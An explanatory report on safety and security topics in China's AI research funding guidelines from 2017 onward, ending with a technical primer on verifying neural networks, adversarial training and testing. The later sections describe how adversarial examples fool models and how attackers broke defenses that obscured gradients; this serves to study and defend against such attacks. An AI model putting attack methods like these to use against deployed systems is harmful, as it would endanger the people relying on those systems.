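# Trustworthy and secure AI topics in China's New Generation AI megaproject and National Key Research and Development Program, 2017 to 2026

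## How a central plan becomes a funded research project in China

China's central government funds research through competitive programs, and for each one it publishes guidelines (*shenbao zhinan*) that list the problems teams may apply to work on. Several AI topics in these guidelines concern safety, security and trustworthiness, including defending models against hostile inputs, proving that a neural network has a stated property, training on private data without exposing it, and sharing control of a car between a driver and a machine. These topics fall under two programs. The New Generation Artificial Intelligence megaproject supports the AI development plan that the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in July 2017. The National Key Research and Development Program is far broader, covering agriculture, energy, the environment, health and industrial technology. The Ministry of Science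 and Technology (MOST) wrote the guidelines for both until a reorganization in 2023 brought in other bodies.

### The 2014 reform

Both programs follow rules that go back to December 2014. Before then, many central departments ran their own research funds. China had set up its first national science program in the early 1980s and kept adding more. According to the government's *Policy Explanation* of the reform plan, the programs had no overall design, and each department managed one piece or one stage. In document 64 of 2014, the State Council complained of duplication, waste, and teams that applied to several funders at once. MOST's Department of Innovation and Development (2017) reprinted the document in its *Collected Documents on the Reform of Centrally Funded Science and Technology Programs*.

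The State Council responded by merging the competitive programs into five types. The National Natural Science Foundation continued to fund basic research. National Science and Technology Major Projects were to deliver strategic products by a deadline. Two other types covered incentives for companies and support for laboratories and talented people. The fifth, the Key R&D Program, absorbed the most: the older 973 and 863 programs for basic and high-tech research, the industrial research money of two other ministries, and the public-interest research funds of 13 departments. The transition ended in 2017.

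The reform also moved the daily work of choosing and supervising projects from ministries to managing agencies (*zhuanye jigou*), which work under contract. Under the *Interim Provisions on Project Managing Agencies* (2021), an agency is a public institution or a non-governmental service organization with its own legal personality, and it handles everything from review to final acceptance. It is less clear how far the separation went in practice, since applicants with questions about the AI megaproject in 2021 had to call the ministry's own High Technology Research and Development Center.

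The Key R&D Program funds projects through key special programs. Each has one theme, such as Cyberspace Security Governance, normally runs for five years, and ends automatically unless the government extends it. Each is meant to take its subject from basic research to demonstration in real use.

Science and Technology Innovation 2030 major projects, such as the AI megaproject, were not among the five types of 2014. MOST's report *Persist in Innovation-Driven Development* (2016) dates the proposal for these projects to 2015. *Pushing the Frontiers* (Zhao, 2016) relays the ministry's description of them as projects that represent national strategic goals, start in a set order and should finish before 2030. They most closely resemble the National Science and Technology Major Projects, which need approval from the Communist Party's central leadership and the State Council, according to the *Management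 Provisions for National Science and Technology Major Projects* (2017) from MOST and two other ministries. The 2025 and 2026 guidelines for the AI megaproject use that name for it.

A megaproject has a longer horizon and a higher political rank, but the difference is small for a professor who wants a grant. When MOST (2021) invited applications to the AI megaproject, it cited document 64 and used the two-step procedure of the Key R&D Program. It also barred anyone already leading a project in either program from applying, and limited each person to two roles across both.

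### From plan to acceptance

Under the 2017 rules for the Key R&D Program, MOST collects research needs from ministries and provinces, and an inter-ministerial conference decides on the overall layout and which key special programs to set up. MOST and its partner departments then write an implementation plan (*shishi fang'an*) for each program, with its goals, the main tasks at each stage of research, and the order in which those tasks will open. The AI megaproject also has an implementation plan, which MOST named as the basis of the 2020 and 2021 guidelines.

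Each year's guideline turns part of the implementation plan into tasks. MOST drafts it with the partner departments and the managing agency, with advice from an expert committee. Every task must have specific, verifiable indicators, and no task may prescribe a technical method, either openly or in disguise. A trial workflow of 2016 added an outside evaluator, who compared the draft with the implementation plan and checked for overlaps between programs. After public comment, MOST publishes the final guideline, names the experts who worked on it, and allows at least 50 days for applications. Classified projects go through a separate channel with no public guideline.

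Applicants begin with a pre-application of about 3,000 Chinese characters that sets out their goals, main idea and earlier work. Reviewers read these without hearing from the applicants. The 2016 workflow called for at least five reviewers per application and no more than 15 applications per reviewer. The agency shortlists three to four times as many applications as it has projects to award. In 2021, shortlisted teams had 30 days to write a full application, which they then defended by video. The 2016 workflow called for a defence panel of at least 15 people and limited the opening talk to 15 minutes, so that most of the session would go to questions. Experts who helped write the guideline could not review applications, and the 2021 notice also barred them from applying.

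A task can appear in a guideline and produce no project. MOST announced in 2021 that if the number of teams competing for a task did not exceed the number of planned projects, it would review none of those teams and would rework the task for a later guideline.

MOST checks that the agency followed the procedure and that the chosen projects fit the guideline. The agency posts the list for objections and signs a task agreement (*renwushu*) with each lead institution. From then on, the project is assessed against this agreement. Most projects are split into sub-projects (*keti*), each with its own leader, and the institution in charge of a sub-project signs a similar agreement with the lead institution.

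Projects lasting three years or more get a mid-term check. Under the trial *Rules for Mid-Term Inspection of Key R&D Program Projects*, five to seven experts in technology, management and finance compare progress with the interim targets in the agreement and judge whether the team can finish. The 2017 rules let a project change its main goals and indicators if MOST reviewed the request and the agency approved it, so a team may have different targets from those in the guideline.

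When the project's term ends, the team has three months to submit its material and the agency has six months to complete the acceptance review, which can draw on peer review, outside tests or users' opinions. Sub-projects are reviewed before the project as a whole, and the detailed rules of the Industry Development Promotion Center of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (2024) keep this order. The 2017 rules had three verdicts: passed, failed, and closed. "Closed" was for teams stopped by circumstances beyond their control.

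The revised *Interim Measures for the Management of the National Key R&D Program* (MOST and the Ministry of Finance, 2024) dropped the third verdict and gave each key special program a lead body, which now writes the implementation plan and the guideline and approves the projects. The revised measures do not require public comment or a 50-day minimum, and they let the lead body decide the timing of publication.

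### The parts of a task

MOST's *2020 Guideline for the "New Generation Artificial Intelligence" Major Project* has 22 tasks in four groups. Task 2.4, on cooperation within swarms of unmanned machines, is fairly typical.

It opens with a paragraph describing the research content (*yanjiu neirong*). Applicants must develop an open architecture for swarms, ways to share and combine sensor data when resources are short, and methods of planning and control that people can guide and trust. They must then test the results in settings such as disaster relief and regional logistics. Each application has to cover everything in the paragraph.

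The task then lists its assessment indicators (*kaohe zhibiao*). The swarm must support at least 100 nodes, let nodes join and leave, handle at least three kinds of complex mission and combine at least three kinds of machine. The team must submit one or two proposals for international standards. It must also carry out at least three kinds of *anquan* (safety or security) test on the swarm's cooperation, but the task neither describes the tests nor sets a pass mark, so a team could meet this requirement even if the swarm performed badly. The neighbouring task 2.5, on the inspection of factory products, is stricter because the system must find more than 97% of defects and reach an accuracy above 95%. Even these thresholds are less strict than they look, because the guideline does not specify which products and images the team must use to measure them.

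Some tasks end with application notes (*shenbao shuoming*) that change the general terms. Task 2.4 has none, so the general terms apply: one or two projects, three to five years, and at most five sub-projects and ten participating institutions. The notes matter most in the basic theory group, where MOST preferred more and smaller projects. For four of those tasks, it allowed up to four projects each, with no more than two institutions per project. For a fifth, on advanced machine learning, it allowed up to ten projects, required their leaders to have been born in 1980 or later, and let applicants choose part of the content.

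MOST also required matching funds for some tasks, with the stated purpose of mobilizing local and market resources. Applicants for task 2.4 had to bring at least two yuan for every yuan of central funds, so a central grant of 10 million yuan meant a project of at least 30 million. The ratio for the chip task was one to one, and MOST set none for basic theory. Under the Key R&D Program's 2016 funding rules, whoever provides the matching funds must commit to them, and equipment and other central grants do not count. If the megaproject applied the same standard, a university group without the backing of a company or local government would have found the terms hard to meet.

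When a guideline calls for "one to two projects", MOST funds two only if the top two applications receive similar scores and use clearly different technical methods. In the 2021 notice, the ministry said that in principle it supports one. If two are funded, both teams work through a first stage, after which an evaluation decides what further support each gets. This form of horse-race funding fits well with the ban on prescribing methods, since the drafters cannot choose between two rival approaches in advance and instead pay for a trial of both. Under the 2016 workflow for the Key R&D Program, only one of the rivals was to survive the evaluation. The AI guidelines of 2020 and 2021 do not specify whether the weaker team loses all further support.

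### *Anquan* and *kexin*

Two words in these documents are hard to translate. *Anquan* covers both safety (the absence of accidental harm) and security (the absence of hostile interference), and *kexin* can mean trustworthy, trusted or credible. A translator could correctly render the title of task 2.1 in the 2020 guideline as "AI safety theory" or "AI security theory", because the task covers both malicious inputs and systems whose failure could hurt people. *Kexin* in that task concerns measuring and verifying a model. In task 2.3 the same two words describe a car that a driver and a computer steer together, where trust depends on the system being able to explain its decisions. MOST's 2021 guideline uses the two words together for protected execution of programs on a shared chip. Elsewhere it uses *anquan* for private data in machine learning and *kexin* for public-health records that institutions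 share through a blockchain. A task's title therefore does not show which problem the ministry had in mind. Searching titles for these words also misses tasks such as the swarm task, which requires *anquan* tests but has neither word in its title.

### Guidelines as evidence

A guideline is good evidence of what the state asked for, in how much detail and on what terms. It appears before anyone has applied, so it cannot show who won funding.

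The guideline also gives little indication of how much money a single project will receive. The 2016 funding rules allow it to give a total for the program but forbid a budget ceiling for any single project before the applicants have submitted their budgets. The 2020 AI guideline therefore gives one figure, 560 million yuan of central funds for all 22 tasks. The average is about 25 million yuan per task, but one task could produce a single project and another ten, so the average is of very little use for estimating a project's budget.

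The indicators also do not show what a team achieved. They are requirements set before the work began, and the agreement that replaced them could change. Evidence on winners and results comes from other sources. The 2017 rules required the managing agency to post the projects it selected, and acceptance verdicts were to be made public unless they were secret. Papers from the Key R&D Program must carry the project's number, so they are often the easiest way to connect a task with the people who worked on it.

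A topic's absence from the public guidelines is harder to interpret than its presence, because the topic may have gone to the National Natural Science Foundation or into a classified guideline.

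## From the 2017 plan to the first guideline of 2018

The State Council's *A Next Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) is document 35 of that year, dated 8 July and released on 20 July. It is mainly a program for drawing level with the leading countries by 2020 and making China the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. Safety takes up much less of the plan, with a paragraph on risks, a few lines of staged goals, and parts of a chapter on supporting measures.

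### Risks, safeguards and deadlines

In the paragraph on risks, the State Council warned that AI could change the structure of employment, upset law and social norms, violate personal privacy and strain the rules of international relations. It expected consequences for government, economic security and social stability, and promised to keep AI development "safe, reliable, and controllable", in the wording of DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). Most of these harms could occur even if every AI system worked as its designers intended. The paragraph does not mention attacks that fool a model or systems that fail in unforeseen situations.

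Elsewhere in the plan, *anquan* often means public security, which AI would help maintain. The State Council wanted video analysis and biometric identification for the police, early warning of natural disasters, and systems that detect changes in the mood of groups in time to preserve social stability.

The chapter on supporting measures is more concrete. It calls for research on civil and criminal liability, a way to trace decisions and hold someone responsible for them, and early safety rules on self-driving cars and service robots, which were closest to everyday use. Designers were to follow a code of conduct. The chapter also calls for solutions to emergencies in complex AI settings, but the State Council did not specify who should prepare them. The State Council listed "robot alienation" among the problems for international study. It did not define the phrase, which may refer to machines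 that slip out of human control.

The same chapter sets out a supervision and evaluation system for AI *anquan*. Supervision was to have two tiers, accountability for designers and monitoring of how people use the product, and to cover every stage from algorithm design to application. The State Council also wanted early warning of AI risks, studies of AI's effects on national security and state secrets, and heavier penalties for abusing data or violating privacy. It told officials to concentrate on employment in the near term and on social ethics in the long term.

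The State Council addressed the technology only in the last few lines of that passage, where it asked for research on the cybersecurity of AI and for evaluations that consider a system's complexity, uncertainty and interpretability (whether people can understand why it produced a result). It also asked for systematic test methods, a test platform that works across fields of application, and security certification. An engineer would recognize this as a program of safety research, but the State Council gave it no budget and named no body to carry it out.

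The deadlines are vague. By 2020, China was to have its first ethical norms, policies and regulations for AI in some areas. By 2025, it was to have an initial system of laws, norms and policies, and the ability to assess and control AI *anquan*. The 2030 goal is a more complete version of the laws and norms, with no further mention of assessment. The State Council set target sizes for the core AI industry of 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and one trillion by 2030, but provided no comparable test for an "ability to assess".

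### One megaproject and many older programs

The State Council arranged the research under the formula "1+N". The "1" was the AI megaproject, which was to focus on basic theory and on technologies that many industries could share. It was also to forecast how AI would develop, study its economic and social effects, and work out countermeasures.

The "N" stood for programs that already existed or that the state had already planned. The State Council's examples included the older megaprojects on chips and basic software, other 2030 projects on brain science and quantum computing, the National Natural Science Foundation, and the Key R&D Program. Many of these were paying for AI research before the plan appeared. For instance, the Key R&D Program's Cloud Computing and Big Data program had run since 2016 and included a research direction on data analysis and "human-like intelligence". For 2018,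 MOST (2017) offered that program 625 million yuan for 20 tasks.

This arrangement spread AI research quickly without a new program for every subject, but it left no program clearly responsible for safety. The State Council did not name the Cyberspace Security program among its examples, and it did not assign any of the programs it named to make AI systems secure.

To carry out the plan, the State Council created an AI Plan Implementation Office inside MOST, with an AI Strategy Advisory Committee to advise on major decisions. A higher-level leading group for science and technology reform was to coordinate the work. MOST, which wrote the research guidelines, therefore also housed the office responsible for the rest of the plan, including law and ethics.

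### The Cyberspace Security program, 2016 to 2020

Cyberspace Security was the existing program most likely to cover attacks on AI. Its five directions were protecting networks and systems, protecting data, managing identities, protecting digital assets such as electronic money, and testing for weaknesses. MOST had opened eight tasks in 2016. MOST's *2017 Guideline for the "Cyberspace Security" Key Special Program* added 14 tasks and 399 million yuan of central funds. The 2018 guideline, which MOST (2017) issued the same year, added six tasks and 153 million yuan. Each of the 14 tasks from 2017 produced a single project, although most guidelines in this program allowed a second.

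Neither guideline treats an AI model as something to secure. The 2017 guideline mentions machine learning in a task on monitoring national networks, where MOST wanted "intelligent learning methods" to discover unknown attacks in traffic, domain names and malicious code. The task does not require teams to check whether an attacker could deceive the detector.

Another 2017 task covers finding weaknesses in software. MOST listed the kinds it meant, such as memory overflows and division by zero, and required the team to find more than 200 serious weaknesses that nobody had reported before. All of these are mistakes in code that a programmer can correct. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. It can work even when the code has no mistakes, because the fault lies in what the model learned from its data. A team could therefore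 meet every indicator of this task without learning anything about adversarial examples.

The task on high-security phones goes furthest toward guaranteed safety. MOST limited the code that controls security to 1,000 lines and required a proof, verified by a third party, that the whole system is secure. This approach works because the critical code is short enough to examine completely. A large neural network has no such small critical part, since its behavior depends on millions of learned numbers, so proving anything about it requires different methods.

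The 2017 guideline also has a task on privacy. It covers *k*-anonymity, which makes each person's record indistinguishable from at least *k* − 1 others, and differential privacy, which adds enough random noise to a published result that one person's data barely affects it. MOST wanted these methods for location records, published data and cloud searches. It did not mention personal data that a model might memorize in training and later reveal. A neighboring task on cryptography includes homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on data that stays encrypted. Homomorphic encryption can also be used for machine learning, but MOST justified the task by the needs of cloud computing, big data and connected devices.

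The six tasks for 2018 are even further from AI. They concern connected devices in smart cities, industrial control systems, data on mobile phones, pay television, electronic invoices and copyright in online video. The industrial task shows that MOST could separate the two senses of *anquan* when it needed to. It requires protection that combines functional safety, which keeps a plant from causing accidents, with information security, which keeps intruders out.

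The program's origins probably explain the gap. MOST based the program on a national science outline for 2006 to 2020 and fixed its main directions before the AI plan existed. The people who drafted the 2018 guideline also came largely from traditional information security. MOST's list of the 17 experts includes researchers from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Tsinghua University, three military institutions and a police research institute, along with an engineer from the Ministry of State Security.

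### The AI megaproject's first guideline

MOST's *2018 Guideline for the "New Generation Artificial Intelligence" Major Project* offered 870 million yuan for 16 tasks, more than twice what Cyberspace Security had offered in 2017. Seven tasks cover basic theory, seven cover common technologies, and two cover sensors and chips. MOST planned up to three projects for each theory task and up to two for each of the others, or at most 39 in all.

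None of the 16 tasks is about safety. The word *anquan* occurs in only two of them, and *kexin* does not occur at all. In its statement of the megaproject's overall aim, MOST promised to deal properly with "new problems and new challenges" that AI might bring, but it did not name any.

Safety appears in Task 1.1, on a new generation of neural networks, as one item in a longer list. The task covers research on nonlinear mapping, *duikang* and security in neural networks, networks that organize their own structure, learning from few or unlabeled examples, and explainability. *Duikang* means confrontation, and in AI it can refer to either attacks on a model or training methods that set two networks against each other. Here it more likely means attacks, because it appears next to "security".

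In MOST's *Draft for Comment on the 2018 Guideline*, task 1.1 already includes explainability but does not mention attacks or security. The ministry added the security item between the draft and the final version, and the public record does not show who persuaded it to do so. Because a project has to cover its whole task, a team that won funding under 1.1 could not formally ignore security.

A project under this task could, however, do very little to make neural networks harder to fool. The task's aim is to reduce the need for large amounts of data and to widen the range of real problems that the networks can solve, and a network could meet both goals without resisting attacks any better. The 2018 guideline also lacks the separate lists of assessment indicators that MOST attached to tasks in 2020. Applicants proposed their own indicators, so one team might have promised a measured improvement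 against a known attack, while another promised a single paper on the subject.

Task 1.6 comes closer to stating a safety problem. It concerns "human-in-the-loop" systems, in which a person takes part in the machine's decisions. Applicants had to model the task, the surroundings and people's behavior, and combine human judgment with machine learning closely enough to avoid "decision risks and loss of control of the system" caused by the limits of AI. The draft already contained this wording.

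The reasoning behind the task resembles that of *Hybrid-Augmented Intelligence* (Zheng, Liu, Ren and colleagues, 2017), a review by researchers at Xi'an Jiaotong University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The review argues that human life is so uncertain and vulnerable, and human problems so open-ended, that no machine can completely replace people. Its Chinese abstract lists uncertainty, vulnerability and openness in the same order as MOST did a year later. MOST's drafters may have taken the phrase from this paper or from the discussions around it.

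Task 1.6 does not depend on the sweeping claim that no machine could ever replace people, because a person can usefully supervise a system that is merely unreliable today. But supervision works only if the person notices the error in time and knows better than the machine what to do, and MOST set no measure for either. In this task, "loss of control" refers only to a system that meets a situation beyond its abilities, and nothing in the text suggests a system that resists correction.

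Task 2.4, on collective intelligence, changed the most between the draft and the final version. The draft was about large communities of programmers, and its "verification" meant testing the software they wrote. In the final version, MOST replaced the programmers with group behavior in general and asked for ways to train, verify and explain that behavior, and for real-time reasoning in confrontations. It is unclear from the text whether the groups consist of people, machines or both. MOST did not name the property to verify or require a particular kind of evidence, so verification could mean anything from a mathematical proof to a trial run.

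A few other tasks deal with related problems under different names. Task 1.2 is based on the fact that AI systems often perform much worse when their surroundings change, which is a common cause of accidents. Task 1.5 requires collective intelligence whose behavior people can predict and whose goals they can guide. The reasoning system in task 2.2 must be traceable and explainable, and task 2.6 requires safe interaction with unmanned vehicles. Counting these tasks makes the guideline look somewhat better on safety, but they have the same weakness as task 1.1, because the applicants decided how to measure success.

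### What became of the plan's commitments

The table sets the main safety commitments of the 2017 plan beside the closest tasks in the first AI guideline.

| Commitment in the 2017 plan | Closest match in the 2018 AI guideline |
|---|---|
| Research on the cybersecurity of AI | Task 1.1, for neural networks only |
| Evaluation of interpretability and uncertainty | Research on explainability in tasks 1.1, 2.2 and 2.4, and on uncertain reasoning in task 1.3 |
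| Systematic test methods and indicators | Performance measures in task 1.2 and evaluation of human-machine systems in task 1.6, neither specific to safety |
| A test platform across fields, and security certification | None |
| Solutions for emergencies in complex settings | Task 1.6, in part |
| An ethical framework for human-machine collaboration | None; tasks 1.6 and 2.5 cover collaboration without ethics |
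| Tracing decisions and assigning responsibility | Traceable reasoning in task 2.2; nothing on responsibility |
| Protection of privacy | None |
| Liability law, and safety rules for cars and service robots | None |
| Early warning, and study of effects on national security | None |
| Study of AI's economic and social effects | None |

A "none" is not always a failure. Legislators handle liability law, and a ministry can write safety rules for robots without a research competition. The Cyberspace Security program had a privacy task, though it was not designed for AI. Classified guidelines may have covered early warning and national security.

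Two of the gaps are harder to excuse. Test methods and a shared test platform are ordinary engineering research, the kind of common technology the megaproject existed to fund. The State Council had also assigned the study of economic and social effects to the megaproject, but none of the 16 tasks covers it.

The guideline's timing may partly justify the decision not to put testing first. It was the first of several guidelines, and the draft tied its tasks to the megaproject's interim goals for 2020. If those goals followed the State Council's timetable, MOST had until 2025 to develop the ability to assess AI systems, and the safety goal for 2020 was limited to initial norms and rules.

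### The projects that followed

Little information is public about the projects under tasks 1.1 and 1.6, and most of it comes from researchers' own web pages. Dalian University of Technology received one project under task 1.1, with Sun Changkai as leader. The project has the same title as the task. The university's *A New Generation of Neural Network Model* (2019) gives the project number as 2018AAA0100300 and the term as December 2019 to December 2024.

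The only sub-project with a clear subject is Dalian University of Technology's *Construction of a Nonlinear Mapping Model of Electrochemical Coupled Neural Network (rBNN)* (2019), led by Fan Jiangli. It set out to model how people see and hear, using a network that imitates the brain's electrical and chemical signals. This matches "nonlinear mapping", the first item in task 1.1, but has no visible connection with security. Another sub-project may have handled attacks and security.

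A second project probably belongs to the same task. According to his profile on X-MOL, a website for researchers, Zhang Yi of Sichuan University leads a megaproject grant on a "new-generation cognitive neural network model". The title fits task 1.1, but the profile gives no project number. Zhang's group is known for medical AI, including the analysis of breast ultrasound and lung images. Because errors in that field can harm patients, the group would have good reason to care about reliability, but that is not evidence that it studied attacks.

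For task 1.6, Guo Yuzhu's page at Beihang University lists project 2018AAA0101400, on the theory and methods of human-in-the-loop hybrid intelligence. The project began in January 2020, and Guo participated but did not lead it. Luo Jie, also at Beihang, lists a project with the same title as task 2.4.

None of these pages contains a result on safety. They do show that the process was slow, since the Dalian project and the human-in-the-loop project began more than a year after the year printed on their guideline. MOST already had a draft of the next guideline by January 2020, so its drafters could not have used the two teams' findings.

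### The governance principles of June 2019

While the first applicants waited, the AI Plan Implementation Office worked on the plan's ethical goals. It set up a National New Generation AI Governance Expert Committee, which made drafting a set of principles its main task for 2019. After an online call for suggestions and several rounds of consultation, the committee published *Governance Principles for the New Generation of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), subtitled "Developing Responsible AI", on 17 June.

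The eight principles are harmony and friendliness, fairness and justice, inclusiveness and sharing, respect for privacy, *anquan* and controllability, shared responsibility, open collaboration, and agile governance. Under harmony and friendliness, the committee wrote that AI should conform to human values, that people should avoid careless misuse, and that abuse and malicious use should be prohibited. Under *anquan* and controllability, it called for systems that are more transparent, explainable, reliable, robust and resistant to interference. It also repeated the State Council's goal for 2025, the ability to assess and control AI *anquan*.

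The principles did not bind grant applicants, but MOST saw them as part of the same effort. In October 2019, Vice-Minister Li Meng listed them alongside the megaproject, 15 open innovation platforms and six local pilot zones as steps in carrying out the 2017 plan. Li said the principles expressed China's basic attitude toward developing responsible AI, according to Huanqiu's *2019 Beijing Zhiyuan Conference Opens* (2019).

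The word "robustness" does not appear in the 2018 guideline, which presented explainability as one research topic among several. In MOST's January 2020 draft guideline, task 1.1 opens by listing the inherent limits of neural networks, including poor robustness and insufficient explainability, and describes the lack of explainability as a defect to repair. The draft also has indicators, including an order-of-magnitude improvement in performance in noisy conditions.

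The principles may have encouraged this change, but they were not its only cause. AI researchers had used both words for years, and explainability was in MOST's guideline before the committee existed. The new indicator is also narrower than "robustness" suggests, because it covers random noise and not deliberate attacks. A network that copes well with noise can still fail when an attacker searches for the one change that defeats it. MOST wrote a separate task for deliberate attacks in 2020.

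## The 2020 task on AI security theory and verification

Task 2.1 of the 2020 guideline, "AI Security Theory and Verification Platform", was the AI megaproject's first task devoted to the security of AI systems. MOST wanted a team to prove mathematically that neural networks behave as they should and to build practical defenses against people who try to fool them. Researchers often pursue these goals separately, and in 2020 they were far from achieving either.

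The research content covers ways to measure how trustworthy a deep-learning model is, formal verification, tools for developing software that contains a neural network, automated testing, and training methods that help models resist malicious inputs. It also covers checking software and hardware together in safety-critical systems, and assessing security over a system's whole life. Each application had to cover all of these topics, so a group that only knew how to attack image classifiers would have needed partners.

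### From the January draft to the March text

MOST's draft of January 2020 listed the task as number 1.6, "Basic Theory of AI Security and Verification Models", in the basic theory group. In the final text of March, MOST moved it to the common technologies group and added a platform to its title. It was the only one of the 22 tasks to change groups.

MOST barely changed the research content, adding only a requirement for a certification procedure to go with the team's verification and testing methods. It changed the indicators more. Formal verification now had to cover one common development framework, the software library engineers use to build and train models, because a fault there can affect every model built with it. MOST also added a platform for attack and defense exercises. It kept the demand for three hardware environments but deleted the draft's examples of graphics processors,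 ARM processors and FPGAs (chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure), so three similar processors might be enough under the final wording.

The move also changed who could do the work, because it shifted the task from the group where MOST preferred several small projects to the general terms, which called for one or two large ones. A single large consortium is a reasonable way to build a platform but a riskier way to develop theory. Nobody knew in 2020 which approach to verification would work for large networks, and four small teams could each have tried a different one.

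MOST gave security somewhat more attention elsewhere in the guideline between January and March. It added the three *anquan* tests to the swarm task, and research on privacy and data leaks to a task on sharing industrial knowledge. In a hospital task, it made informed consent a condition for monitoring patients' habits. It also replaced "robust" with "trustworthy" in the title of the task on human-machine driving. MOST did not explain these changes, and most of them are only a few words long.

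### Proving that a network has a property

In formal verification, an engineer precisely defines a set of inputs and a property that the network's output must have for every input in the set. A program called a verifier then looks for a proof or a counterexample, and sometimes runs out of time before finding either. A proof covers the whole set, including inputs that a million tests would leave unchecked.

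MOST named consistency, reachability and safety as the properties to verify, but did not define them. Reachability usually concerns the outputs that a system can produce from a given set of inputs, and safety means that none of these outputs is in a forbidden region. Consistency is vaguer, but presumably means that the system's internal structure and behavior both match what the designers intended.

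In a well-known example from aviation, Katz, Barrett and colleagues introduced the verifier Reluplex in 2017 and tested it on small networks that advise pilots on how to avoid a collision. One property required that the network never output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. The inputs are distances, angles and speeds, so an engineer can express "directly ahead and approaching" as a range for each input.

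Photographs are much harder to describe in this way, because nobody can write down the ranges of pixel values that show a pedestrian. Researchers therefore usually prove only that small changes to one particular picture cannot change the network's answer. They call this certified robustness.

### A worked example, and why deep networks are harder

Suppose a classifier takes an input (x₁, x₂) and computes the score 2x₁ − x₂. It accepts the input if the score is positive and rejects it if the score is negative. The input (0.5, 0.4) has a score of 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6, so the classifier accepts it.

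An attacker can now change each input by at most e. The most damaging change lowers x₁ by e, which reduces the score by 2e, and raises x₂ by e, which reduces it by another e. The score therefore cannot fall below 0.6 − 3e. This is positive for any e below 0.2, which proves that no such change can make the classifier reject the input. For any e above 0.2, the attacker can succeed. With e = 0.25, for example, the attacker can reach (0.25, 0.65), which has a score of −0.15, and the classifier rejects it.

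In the same way, the score of any linear classifier can move by at most e times the sum of the weights' sizes, ignoring their signs. This suggests why images are so easy to attack, since they have many inputs and changes too small to see can add up to a large change in the score. With 1,000 inputs and weights of 0.1 or −0.1, the score can move by 100e, so a score of 0.6 is safe only if each input changes by less than 0.006.

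A deep network has many layers, with a nonlinear function between them. The most common one, ReLU, leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative numbers with zero. If the attacker cannot change the sign of any number that enters a ReLU, the network is linear over the inputs the attacker can produce, and the simple sum still works. Each neuron whose sign could change gives the verifier two cases. Ten such neurons give up to 1,024 combinations, and 300 give up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Good verifiers rule out most combinations without checking each one, but Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every network.

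An approach that needs less computation is to calculate a range of possible values for each neuron, one layer at a time. The true value always lies within the range, but the range can be much too wide. For example, with the same input and e = 0.1, suppose a different network has two identical neurons, A and B, which both compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and its final score is 0.1 + A − B. The difference x₁ − x₂ can lie anywhere from −0.1 to 0.3, so both neurons have outputs between 0 and 0.3. Since A and B are always equal, the score is always 0.1 and no attack can succeed. But a verifier that keeps only the ranges must allow for A being 0 while B is 0.3. It calculates that the score could fall to −0.2, so it fails to certify a safe network.

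Real networks rarely contain exact copies, but their neurons share inputs, so the same kind of overestimate occurs and tends to grow with each layer. Better verifiers also track how neurons depend on one another, which gives narrower ranges but takes more time.

### Training networks to resist attacks

In adversarial training, engineers attack the network while it is still learning. For each training example, the computer looks for the small change that increases the network's error most. It usually does this by following the gradient, the direction in which the error rises fastest, for several steps. It then adjusts the network's weights to reduce the error on the altered example, and repeats the process with the next batch. In symbols, the aim is to find the weights θ that minimize the average of

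max L(θ, x + δ, y), over all changes δ of at most e per input,

where x is the example, y its correct label and L the error. In the linear example, the search would find the worst change at once. In a deep network it may miss the worst change, so good results against the search do not prove that the network is robust. Training also takes several times longer, because each step of the search means another pass through the network.

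Many defenses looked strong only because they disrupted the search for successful attacks. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defenses from a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on making the gradient useless to an attacker. They modified their attacks and broke six of the seven completely and the seventh partly. MOST apparently had this problem in mind, since it wanted research on more effective ways to measure defenses.

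Certified training replaces the search with a verifier and reduces the largest error that the verifier cannot rule out. This error is an upper bound on the worst case, while the largest error found by an attack, which adversarial training reduces, is a lower bound. This is probably what MOST meant when it asked for research on how adversarial training relates to verification.

The resulting networks are easier to verify but less accurate. CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and ordinary networks classify more than 90% of its test images correctly. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues reported one of the best certified results of the time. For about 33% of the test images, their network gave the correct answer with a proof that changing each color value by up to 8/255 of its full range could not alter it. By 2022, other designs had raised this to about 40%, which is still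 too low for most uses.

MOST also specified that certifiable models should scale. Randomized smoothing, a method that does scale, had produced strong results in a 2019 paper by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter. It adds random noise to an input thousands of times, classifies each noisy copy and takes a majority vote. If the noise has strength σ and one class would win a share p of the votes, no change smaller than σ × Φ⁻¹(p) can alter the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the limit is about 1.16. This limit applies to the total size of the change across all pixels, whereas the limit in the earlier example applied to each input separately.

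This works for a network of any depth because the calculation uses only the network's votes. But each guaranteed answer takes thousands of runs, and there is a small chance that the guarantee is wrong because the computer estimates p from a sample.

### Three methods from software testing

Proofs often take too much computation, so MOST also asked for automated testing methods for white-box settings, where testers can inspect the network's weights and internal activity, and for black-box settings, where they can only submit inputs and see the outputs. It named three established methods.

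Differential testing gives the same input to several systems that do the same job and checks whether their outputs disagree. If two driving models steer left and a third steers right on the same picture, at least one is probably wrong, and the tester can tell this without a label for the picture. DeepXplore, a 2017 system by Pei and colleagues, used this method to find thousands of errors in image, driving and malware-detection models. The method works in a black-box setting, though DeepXplore used the models' gradients to find disagreements faster. Differential testing misses any mistake that all the models share, which is a serious weakness when they learned from the same data.

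Mutation testing checks how well a program's tests find faults. Programmers deliberately introduce small faults and count how many the tests catch. For a neural network, the fault might be some wrong labels in the training data, a missing layer or a few altered weights. If the tests expose 80 of 100 faulty versions, the score is 80%, and the tester can add inputs that expose the other 20. A high score is encouraging only if the artificial faults resemble real ones, and nobody is sure what a realistic fault in a set of learned weights looks like.

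Dynamic symbolic execution runs a program on an ordinary input and records which way it went at each branch. A solver then looks for a new input that would reverse one of these decisions, so that the next run takes a different path. In a neural network, every ReLU is a branch. On the input (0.5, 0.4), the neuron ReLU(x₁ − x₂) is active because the difference is positive. To make it inactive, the solver must find an input where x₁ − x₂ is zero or less, such as (0.4, 0.5). The method normally requires a white-box setting and, like exact verification, becomes slow on large networks because they have too many paths.

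Testing can prove that a network makes errors, but it cannot rule out errors on untested inputs. It can still handle much larger networks than formal proof can, and MOST's targets reflect this difference.
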